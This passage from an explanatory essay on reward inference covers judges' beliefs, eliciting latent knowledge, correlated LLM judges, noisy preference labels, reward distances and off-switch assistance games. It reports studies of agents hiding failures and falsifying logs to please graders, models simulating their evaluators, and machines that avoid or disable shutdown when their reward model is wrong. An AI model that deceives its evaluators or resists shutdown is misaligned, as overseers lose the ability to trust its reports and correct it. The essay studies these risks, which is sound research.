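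Lang and colleagues describe the general form of this ambiguity. The *return function* gives the total reward of each complete run. Even with unlimited comparisons and a correct model of the judge, the analyst can't distinguish the true return function from one that differs by a constant, or by any function that some reward function could produce and that averages to zero under the judge's beliefs whatever the judge observes. Here, lowering s by 10 and raising f by 90 changes the average by 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 90, which is zero. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best even if the environment stays the same.

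A further assumption can remove the ambiguity. If the judge cares about the installation and not the log, a hidden failure is as bad as a visible one, so f is −10 and s must be 10. The answer still depends on what the analyst assumes the judge believes. An analyst who thought the judge trusted clean logs with probability 0.8 would infer that a success is worth 12.5. Lang and colleagues prove that when no ambiguity remains, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause at most proportional errors in the inferred returns. The constant of proportionality can be large, though, if the evidence is barely enough to remove the ambiguity.

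Lang and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated installation problems. The ordinary method chose the wrong action in all four, while a method given the judge's beliefs chose correctly in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the evidence didn't determine the answer.

Real judges' beliefs are harder to know, and they can change. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that priming people with different beliefs about what an agent could do changed which behaviours they preferred. A judge who has just heard that an agent is reliable might therefore rate the same log differently than they would have before.

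### Modelling the judge's beliefs

Nobody forms a belief about every detail of a computer's state, so Lang and Forré model judges as estimating a few features and rating what they think they see. This model can recover the right values even from a judge who makes mistakes.

In one of their examples, a judge rates four pieces of code. One contains a security vulnerability that the judge doesn't notice, and the other three have none. The ratings give no evidence of how much the judge minds vulnerabilities, so even a reward function that favors them fits the ratings perfectly. Suppose the judge also rates a fifth piece and notices its vulnerability. They rate it −4, and rate the piece whose vulnerability they missed 1 because it looks like ordinary valid code. If the two pieces are otherwise alike, a vulnerability must be worth −5, and the piece rated 1 is really worth −4.

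The judge can therefore miss a kind of flaw many times, as long as they sometimes recognise it. The analyst also has to know what the judge noticed in each case, and the trained system has to detect what the judge missed. If no judge ever recognises a kind of flaw, their ratings can't show how bad it is.

The analyst's model can be broader than the judge's own concepts. Lang and Forré prove that such a model works if it can represent every combination of true values and ratings that the judge's concepts allow, and if no ambiguity remains. But broadening the model can add ambiguity and never removes it. They illustrate this with a simulated hand that presses a button on a small grid while the judge watches from below. If the analyst knows that only presses matter but lets their value depend on position, a reward for pressing in one position and an equal penalty for pressing in its mirror image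 cancel out in every rating. If the analyst instead assumes that orientation doesn't matter, the ratings determine the rewards.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) objects that somebody has to specify the judge's possible beliefs by hand, which isn't practical for open-ended tasks. This is a strong objection to the 2024 method, though Lang and Forré's untested proposal to use a language model's internal features might avoid it.

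Li and colleagues instead train a monitor that reads the full record of what the agent did. Each accusation that a separate verifier confirms earns the monitor a reward and the agent a penalty. In the installation example, hiding failures raises the average rating by 9 and half the runs contain a failure, so the penalty would have to exceed 18 to outweigh the gain from hiding failures. In tests on small language models, the method beat the strongest alternative by 26 percent at reducing deception in role-playing tasks, and it still worked when the monitor was weaker than the agent. But the record has to contain evidence of the failure, and the verifier has to recognise it.

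### Asking the system what it knows

An agent that deletes an error message has information about the failure that the judge lacks, so developers could try to train it to answer questions truthfully. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this is difficult.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes an imagined AI system that guards a diamond. Part of the system, the *predictor*, predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans end with the diamond gone and the camera altered to show it still in place. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Developers therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on plans simple enough for people to know the right answer.

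Training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. People's conclusions are correct on the training questions, so both reporters give the same answers, and training can't distinguish them however many questions of this kind the developers add. But when a plan makes the video misleading, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

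Mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse. Suppose people get 1 answer in 100 wrong, in ways that a reporter can learn to predict. Out of 10,000 training answers, the direct translator fails to match 100, while the human simulator matches them all, so training favours the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues considered richer training data and penalties meant to favour the direct translator, and argued that each could fail. They wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected any proposal that could fail in even one case. Their arguments therefore don't show which reporter would usually result from training.

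The problem is still open. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalises the argument in two theorems about *evaluation simulators*, agents that give whatever answer their evaluator would consider true. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that maximises the training objective in all circumstances is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, developers may still get an evaluation simulator, provided their method does not favour some agents over others that are equally capable in training.

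The title is stronger than the second theorem, which proves that an evaluation simulator is possible but not that one is likely. It also doesn't cover methods that look inside the agent, or learning algorithms that happen to favour honest answers. On the other hand, Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables. Real systems may not, and that would add the translation difficulties of the pointers problem.

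*MechELK* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model's internal state. It finds a direction in that state that seems to represent what the model knows, then pushes the state along it to bring out the answer. To decide how hard to push, the researchers use a small set of questions for which they already know what the model knows. This calibration can distinguish truth from human opinion only if the set includes questions that people would get wrong.

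Another approach is to vary the judge. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to check a user's answers to one-digit additions, and partly rewarded it for agreeing with the user. Each prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, they told the model that the evaluator couldn't be swayed at all, a setting it had never encountered. It accepted 21.6 percent of wrong answers, while a model trained without these descriptions accepted 47.9 percent.

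The idea resembles watching a person in several environments, because a reporter that simulates its judge should change its answers when the judge's description changes. But three of the nine training runs failed, and the experiment was fairly easy because truthful answers already received more reward than agreement from some of the evaluators in training, so the model didn't have to generalise far. A description of a judge who can detect a hidden theft would be much further from anything in the training data.

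There is also evidence that training can make a model pay more attention to its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared early and late versions of a model trained with reinforcement learning, testing each under different beliefs about what the grader rewarded. The late version broke promises and falsified logs far more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task than when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, while the early version behaved much the same under either belief. This doesn't prove that the model simulates its judges when it answers questions, but it makes the human simulator harder to dismiss as purely theoretical.

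### Using several judges

If several judges assess the same cases, their agreements can reveal both how accurate they are and what really happened. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. These judges are answering a factual question, unlike people who want different things, so when two of them disagree, at least one is wrong.

Suppose three judges each decide whether an installation succeeded. Half the installations succeed, and each judge is as likely to misjudge a success as a failure. Their errors are also independent. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are p₁ and p₂,

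agreement = p₁ p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

which we can rewrite as

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Suppose the first and second judges agree on 74 percent of cases, the first and third on 66 percent, and the second and third on 62 percent. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8. The positive value gives accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The negative value gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, because judges who are usually wrong can agree just as often. The analyst can exclude the negative value by assuming that at least one judge does better than chance.

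The accuracies then determine how much weight to give each judge. If all three report success, the odds of success are 9 × 4 × 2.33 to 1, a probability of about 99 percent. If only the best judge reports success, the probability is 49 percent, so that judge's report counts for almost as much as the other two combined.

Dawid and Skene's model also lets each judge have different error rates for successes and failures. With three judges, the model has seven unknowns: six error rates and the share of successes. The eight possible patterns of answers provide seven independent proportions, which is generally just enough to determine them. Two judges would provide only three proportions for five unknowns. A program can start from the majority verdict in each case, estimate every judge's error rates, use these to revise the verdicts, and repeat until the results settle.

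### When judges make the same mistakes

The calculation assumes that the judges' errors are independent. Suppose all three judges read the same log, and the log is misleading in one case in five, equally often for successes and failures. If the judges read the log correctly 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time, with independent errors, they agree at the same rates as before. The method again returns accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but these now measure how well the judges read the log. Their accuracies in judging the installation are 0.74, 0.68 and 0.62. When all three report success, the method still gives a 99 percent probability of success, but the true probability is 79 percent.

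The judges' answers are independent once we know what the log suggests, so the method finds that hidden variable rather than the actual outcome. The human simulator makes the same substitution. Adding more judges who read the same log would only increase the method's confidence in that variable.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) proposes a method that doesn't assume independence, which is to look for every combination of accuracies and shared errors that fits the answers. This usually leaves a range of possible accuracies. In the example, the first two judges disagree on 26 percent of cases, and one of them must be wrong each time, so they can't both be more than 87 percent accurate. But both could be much less accurate if they made all their other mistakes on the same cases, and their agreement rate alone wouldn't reveal it.

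Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and these models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also greater between more accurate models, so better judges may be less independent of each other.

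Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the cost of this overlap. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged how one sentence relates to another: whether it follows, contradicts it or neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as the truth for each of 1,000 items, and estimated the number of independent votes as

k / (1 + (k − 1) φ)

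Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 count as 2.18 votes, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would count as only about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0 percent of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8 percent. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges would almost always have been right. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

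Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagreed on. But the panel was also worth only about two votes when it compared pairs of chatbot replies, so the result doesn't depend on one kind of question.

Better ways of combining the votes helped little. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting judges by accuracy closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when Kohli gave these methods access to the correct answers. Kohli also cites earlier work in which a method that models the causes judges share reduced errors by up to 25 percent.

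A more direct remedy is to choose judges who rely on different evidence. One could read the installation log while another tries to run the software. Nine models that read only "payment sent" could not tell that the rent transfer had bounced, but a judge who saw the bank's record or a message from the landlord could.

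## Testing the estimate and acting under the doubt that remains

Analysts usually test an estimate by setting aside some of the person's choices, fitting the model to the rest and checking how well it predicts the ones set aside. The rent assistant's developer could fit the model to three years of payments and test it on the fourth. This catches some errors, such as fitting the model to chance patterns. But observationally equivalent hypotheses predict the set-aside choices equally well. "Likes a cushion" and "is waiting for the salary" would score the same on the fourth year, as would the true and shaped rewards in the two rooms while the door stays open.

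For comparisons, the usual score is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the option the person chose. It also ignores how far apart the two scores are. Suppose people pick A over B 90 percent of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2 in the softmax model with β = 1. If someone swaps the labels on a random fifth of the answers, A wins only 74 percent of the time and the gap falls to about 1. A model trained on those answers still ranks A first, so its accuracy on clean test data doesn't change.

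### Swapped preferences

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, studied whether people notice when their answer is swapped and how swapped answers affect a reward model. In the first experiment, 50 online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed one reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. On four of these pages, the reply shown was the one they had rejected.

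The 50 participants failed to report 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of them missed all four of theirs. Psychologists call this *choice blindness* and had already found it with photographs of faces and with moral and political opinions.

When asked to justify their choice, participants praised something found only in the substituted reply after 21 percent of the swaps. After 35 percent, they described the reply they had originally chosen, so they seem to have remembered their reasons without noticing the switch. Most of the other justifications were too vague to trace to either reply. The page showed a single reply with no label, so participants had to spot the swap from memory. The experiment shows that asking people to justify a recorded choice is a poor way to catch a wrong label. Missing a swap doesn't show that the original choice was arbitrary, and 91 percent is not an estimate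 of how many labels in a real dataset are wrong.

In another experiment, Wu took about 160,000 human comparisons of chatbot replies, swapped the labels on a random share of them and trained reward models of two sizes. The *reward margin* is the average gap between a model's scores for the preferred and rejected replies in unaltered test data. It halved when 16 percent of the labels were wrong for the smaller model, and when 33 percent were wrong for the larger one. The smaller model's accuracy hardly moved until the damage was severe:

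| Labels swapped | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

Halving every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so a smaller margin is not harmful in itself. The last column is a better sign of damage. With a tenth of the labels swapped, the model reversed its ranking of 11 percent of the pairs, but nearly half of these reversals happened to match the test labels, so the accuracy score barely changed.

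Mistakes on close calls did more harm than random ones. When Wu swapped the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model ranked 40 percent of test pairs differently, compared with 23 percent when the swaps were in the pairs with the largest margins. This is worrying because close calls are where people are most likely to be unsure.

A reward model's own scores can't be used to test the estimate either. With 50 percent of the labels flipped, the labels contained no information, and the clean model scored the corrupted model's highest-scoring reply out of 64 no better than one picked at random. Yet the corrupted model's top score kept rising as the number of replies grew.

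Using language models instead of people doesn't remove the problem. When Wu calmly told 15 older models that they had preferred the reply they had rejected, nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false statement between 4 and 33 percent of the time. When explicitly pressed to reconsider, the median model gave in 91 percent of the time.

### Whether the answers express preferences

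Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether an answer expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. Such answers are called *non-attitudes*. A *constructed preference* is one a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so it may change with the wording. Other answers reflect a fault in the procedure, such as a task the person misread. The rest are genuine preferences, though some are weak.

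To tell them apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose asking the same question again later, rewording it without changing its meaning, reordering the options, and asking several questions about the same value. None of these checks would catch an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", because that person's answers are consistent.

Two existing datasets contain inconsistent ratings. In PRISM, one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one annotator gave 100 to a request about sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another with the same meaning. Among 281 pairs of ratings for equivalent requests, 17 percent differed by more than 30 points.

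These errors do not simply cancel out. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and leaving out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of requests. But the new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency may just favour strict annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves reward models.

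There is a good case for the standard view. Many comparisons include one clearly better reply, and most people probably have a stable preference about those. Someone who picks A 75 percent of the time has a weak preference that a softmax model can represent, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept. Analysts can also add parameters for careless annotators and confusing questions. Repeating every question would be expensive.

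Ghafouri and colleagues reply that extra noise parameters treat every inconsistency as the same kind of error. An answer with no preference behind it should count for little or nothing, but if an answer depends on the wording, the question should be improved. This distinction seems right for questions about values and less important for questions about obvious quality. Repeating and rewording a small sample of questions would take modest effort and show which kind of inconsistency a dataset contains.

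### Tests on which the hypotheses disagree

A test is informative when the remaining hypotheses predict different results. The rent assistant's developer could hide every month with an unusual payday, rather than random payments, then fit the model to the ordinary months and see whether it predicts the unusual ones. A second source of evidence can also test the estimate. If an estimate based on payment dates is right, it should also predict the user's lowest balance and their answer to a direct question. Agreement between sources is weak evidence when they all miss the same information, as judges do when they all read the same log.

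Simulated people allow a more direct test, because the analyst knows their true rewards and can compute regret. But if the simulation uses the same observation model as the method, the test can't reveal that the model is wrong about real people. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, reduced this risk when they trained an assistant to help players build houses in the video game Minecraft. They made eight models of a human player, trained an assistant with each and tested every assistant with the other models too. They also compared the models with real players:

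| Model of the player | Error in predicting a real player's next action | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation only | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation and planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The imitator predicted individual actions best but built only about half as much as real players, probably because its small errors accumulated. A developer who tested only next-action predictions would have chosen it. Laidlaw and colleagues instead used the third model, which led to better assistants.

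### Distances between reward functions

When the true rewards are known, an analyst also needs a way to measure how far the estimate is from them. Subtracting one set of rewards from the other is misleading. In the two rooms, the true and shaped rewards for moving from B differ by 10, yet both reward functions lead to the same behaviour while the door is open.

Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC in 2020 that ignores shaping and scale. It first replaces each reward function R with a standard version:

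C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, Y, Z) − R(s, Y, Z) − γR(X, Y, Z) ]

Here X and Z are random states and Y is a random action, all drawn from distributions that the analyst chooses. Potential shaping cancels out of C. The distance is then

√((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two standard versions over a chosen set of transitions. A distance of 0 means that the two differ only by shaping and scale, and 1 means that they are opposites. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits the regret from acting on the wrong reward function. The limit holds under any transition probabilities, provided the chosen transitions cover those that the policies lead to. But it grows with the size of the rewards, so it can be very loose when large rewards make little difference to which policy is best.

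Skalse, Lucy Farnik and colleagues introduced a family of distances called STARC in 2023, which take the transition probabilities into account. One version starts from any fixed policy and computes

c(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s)

where V is the value of following that policy under the reward function r. This removes both shaping and redistribution. The analyst then divides the results by their overall size, which removes scale, and measures how far apart the two sets of numbers are. With "always stay" as the fixed policy, the first step gives these values for the two rooms:

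| Action | True, door open | Shaped, door open | True, door locked | Shaped, door locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from A | 4 | 4 | −0.5 | 8.5 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from B | −5.5 | −5.5 | −1 | −10 |

The distance is 0 with the door open and 0.55 with it locked, on a scale from 0 to 1. EPIC doesn't use the transition probabilities, so its value is the same in both cases, about 0.68 if all states, actions and transitions count equally. EPIC's value would be 0 if the shaping depended on the state the person actually reaches, because that kind of shaping is harmless in every environment.

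STARC distances come with two guarantees. Suppose someone switches from one policy to another that looks at least as good under the estimated rewards. The true loss is then at most

U × distance × (true value of the best policy − true value of the worst)

where U is a constant that depends on the environment. There is also always some switch of this kind that loses at least L times the same product, where L is another positive constant. A small enough distance is therefore safe, and a large one means that some apparent improvement would do real harm.

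An analyst can compute the distance between reward estimates from two sources, or between the most different candidates that fit the data, but nobody can compute the distance from an estimate to a real person's true rewards.

### Predictions that every candidate shares

The analyst doesn't need to know which candidate is right when they all make the same prediction. Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues worked out when this happens for softmax models of sequential choice in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021). One case, which we have already seen, is when someone removes an option.

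Another case is adding a known amount to a reward. Suppose someone pays the person in the two rooms a bonus worth 1 for every step they stay in B. The true reward for staying there rises from 1 to 2, and the shaped reward rises from 0 to 1. The two reward functions still differ only by shaping, so both predict that the person will stay in B 97 percent of the time, up from 81 percent.

Now suppose someone doubles the reward for staying in B. The true reward again rises from 1 to 2, and the person again stays 97 percent of the time. But the shaped reward is 0 and doubling it leaves it at 0, so the shaped reward function predicts no change. An analyst can therefore predict the effect of a fixed bonus from behaviour alone, but may not be able to predict that of a percentage change. Kalouptsidi and colleagues give examples of both kinds of prediction for firms deciding whether to enter a market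 and for farmers choosing how to use their land.

When the candidates' predictions differ, the analyst can report their range. For the locked door, that range is too wide to plan with, so the analyst needs either more evidence or a rule for acting without it.

### Averaging, caution and asking

Suppose the rent assistant is handling its first month in which the salary arrives early. Paying in full today is worth 10 if the user was only waiting for the salary and −10 if they like to keep a cushion. Waiting is worth −10 in the first case and 10 in the second. Paying half is worth 3 either way. The assistant can also ask the user and then do what they want, but asking subtracts 1 because it interrupts them.

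| Choice | User was waiting for the salary | User likes a cushion |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in full | 10 | −10 |
| Wait | −10 | 10 |
| Pay half | 3 | 3 |
| Ask first | 9 | 9 |

Let p be the probability that the user was waiting for the salary. On average, paying in full is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. If the assistant can't ask and maximises the average value, it pays in full when p is above 65 percent. If it instead chooses the option with the best worst case, it pays half even when p is 99.9 percent.

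If it can ask, paying without asking is best only when 20p − 10 is more than 9, so p must be above 95 percent. *PACT* (2026), which describes a robot that helps people with household tasks, uses the same kind of threshold. The robot asks when the estimated probability that it needs to ask exceeds the cost of asking divided by the cost of a mistake. In the payment example, that ratio is 1/20, or 5 percent.

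The penalty for asking also depends on when the assistant last asked. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), it is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. Unreliable answers also make asking less valuable. Suppose the user misunderstands one question in ten and the assistant is already 90 percent sure that it should pay. An answer against paying would only lower its confidence to 50 percent, and it would then pay half. Asking is therefore worth about 7.5, while paying at once is worth 8.

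Averaging relies on odds that more payment records can't improve. An assistant that is 96 percent sure of one hypothesis after ten years of ordinary months favored it over the other by the same odds at the start, so the records give it no reason to skip the question.

Worst-case choice doesn't need these odds, which is why it helped the robot that had never seen lava. But it depends heavily on which candidates the analyst includes. If any potential is possible, some candidate makes almost any new action look disastrous. Minimising the largest regret is often less extreme. The largest regret is 7 for paying half and 10 for tossing a coin between paying and waiting. The 10 is half the worst possible regret, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's bound.

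Asking is clearly best for the rent. When nobody is available to answer, averaging is reasonable for small, frequent decisions, and more caution makes sense when a mistake would be hard to reverse.

### Assistance games

In an *assistance game*, choosing between acting and asking is part of the problem the machine has to solve. A person and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H is the person's action and a_R is the machine's. Only the person knows θ, which determines what counts as a good outcome. The machine has a prior over θ and treats the person's actions as evidence about it.

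Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed a very simple version in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide whether to switch the robot off. If the robot could never learn more about θ, its doubt would make no difference, because it would behave the same if it replaced all the possible reward functions with their average. The person's decision changes this by giving the robot new evidence about θ.

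Suppose the plan is worth 10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. The person makes the right decision with probability q. Acting at once is worth 20p − 10, while proposing the plan is worth

10pq − 10(1 − p)(1 − q) = 10(p + q − 1)

Proposing an action is better than taking it whenever q, the person's reliability, is greater than p, the robot's confidence, so the robot defers in those cases. If the person never makes mistakes, deferring is never worse than acting. But if the robot is 95 percent sure and the person is right 90 percent of the time, the robot acts without deferring to the person.

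A robot can be right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Exaggerating a robot's uncertainty about what a person wants would make it more deferential but less useful. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

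### When deference ends

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* raises an objection to relying on this kind of doubt. A machine that is unsure what people want may do better by observing them until it has learned what it can and then acting without them. Once it has learned what it can, the argument that people know something it doesn't no longer gives it a reason to let them switch it off.

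This may be harmless if the machine has learned the right values. Some doubt may remain however long it watches, but that alone is not enough to make it defer. Waiting for a person's decision is useful only if the decision depends on which hypothesis is true, and in an ordinary month both kinds of rent payer would approve the same payment date.

A wrong model is more dangerous. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the machine believe the risky action is worth 2 or 54. The machine is then still uncertain about θ, but the risky action looks better either way, so no instruction changes its choice. It loses 50 in 5 percent of cases, an average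 loss of 2.5, which is more than the 2 it could earn at best.

Telling the faulty machine to shut down doesn't help, because it has no reason to obey. Carey shows that hard-coding obedience to the shutdown command makes the average outcome positive again, at 0.9. But the faulty machine will avoid the state in which the command works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correct machine shut itself down. A reward that exactly matches what the machine would lose by shutting down works only if avoiding the command would reduce the machine's reward.

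Carey concludes that an off switch should depend on one small, well-tested component rather than on the whole prior and reward model being right. The argument is strong because people need the switch most when the rest of the system has failed.

Later work clarifies the limits of the original result. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine in an assistance game will respect shutdown under four conditions, including that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine knows what the person has observed. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that a machine without uncertainty will disable its off switch if people make mistakes. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that uncertainty may not be enough, because a machine might not value learning, or might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. *Core Safety Values for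 Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that when machines can also tamper with their rewards, maximising a single reward can't meet all five standard requirements for accepting correction in every such problem.

Even a machine with the right list of goals can be impossible to correct in the short term. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. One goal needs two more blocks at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Let b be the robot's prior probability for the first goal. If the person places a block at the side, an ordinary inverse method reasons that someone with the first goal would always do this and someone with the second would do it half the time. The probability of the first goal becomes

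2b / (1 + b)

If b is below one third, this is still less than one half, so the robot puts its block on top. If the person starts with the top instead, the robot puts its block at the side. Either way, the robot builds the second shape, and a person who wants the first can't prevent it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot treat the person's move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wants the second shape would start with the top, because that move identifies it unambiguously. The robot therefore infers that starting at the side means the first shape, whatever the prior. They prove that one round of this reasoning is enough when every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. But the method relies on people choosing their moves this way. Someone who wants the second shape but starts at the side without thinking would now get the wrong one.

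Assistance games have also become practical at a larger scale. Earlier work considered fewer than 20 possible goals, while the Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues built has more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an assistant that hardly helped, apparently because it had to learn to predict the goal and act on the prediction at the same time. AssistanceZero separates these tasks by using a neural network to predict the house the player wants to build and the player's next actions, and a search procedure to plan from those predictions.

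With a simulated player, AssistanceZero built about 26 percent of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built only 3 percent. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed that AssistanceZero often removed the remaining wrong blocks after they had removed one or two.

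The assistant learned this from its uncertainty about the goal, without any rule about corrections. But every goal was a house from the same collection as its training examples, and the reward counted correct blocks. The experiment shows that a machine can learn from corrections when its model of what people might want is roughly right. It does not test Carey's objection about wrong models.
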